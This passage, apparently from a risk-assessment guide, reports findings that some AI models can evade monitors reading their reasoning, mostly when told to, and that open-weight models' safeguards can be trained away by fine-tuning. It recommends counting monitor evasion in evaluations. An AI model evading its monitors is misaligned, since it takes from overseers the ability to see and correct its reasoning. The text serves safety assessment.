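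How well those layers work also depends on the model's abilities. OpenAI found that models of Astra's class could evade the monitors that read their reasoning, mostly in tests that instructed them to do so. It saw signs that this may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. An assessor should add "evading the monitor" to the list of tasks in the second step and rate its demands like those of any other task. If a new version of a model is better at monitoring its own thinking, a safeguard that worked on the old version could become less effective, even if the model's score on every direct test of harm stayed the same.

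Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also try to train away its built-in safeguards. In October, AISI reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering worked and was selective, but its effects might not survive fine-tuning. For such models, the profile in the fourth step should include the scores testers get after trying to restore the missing abilities.
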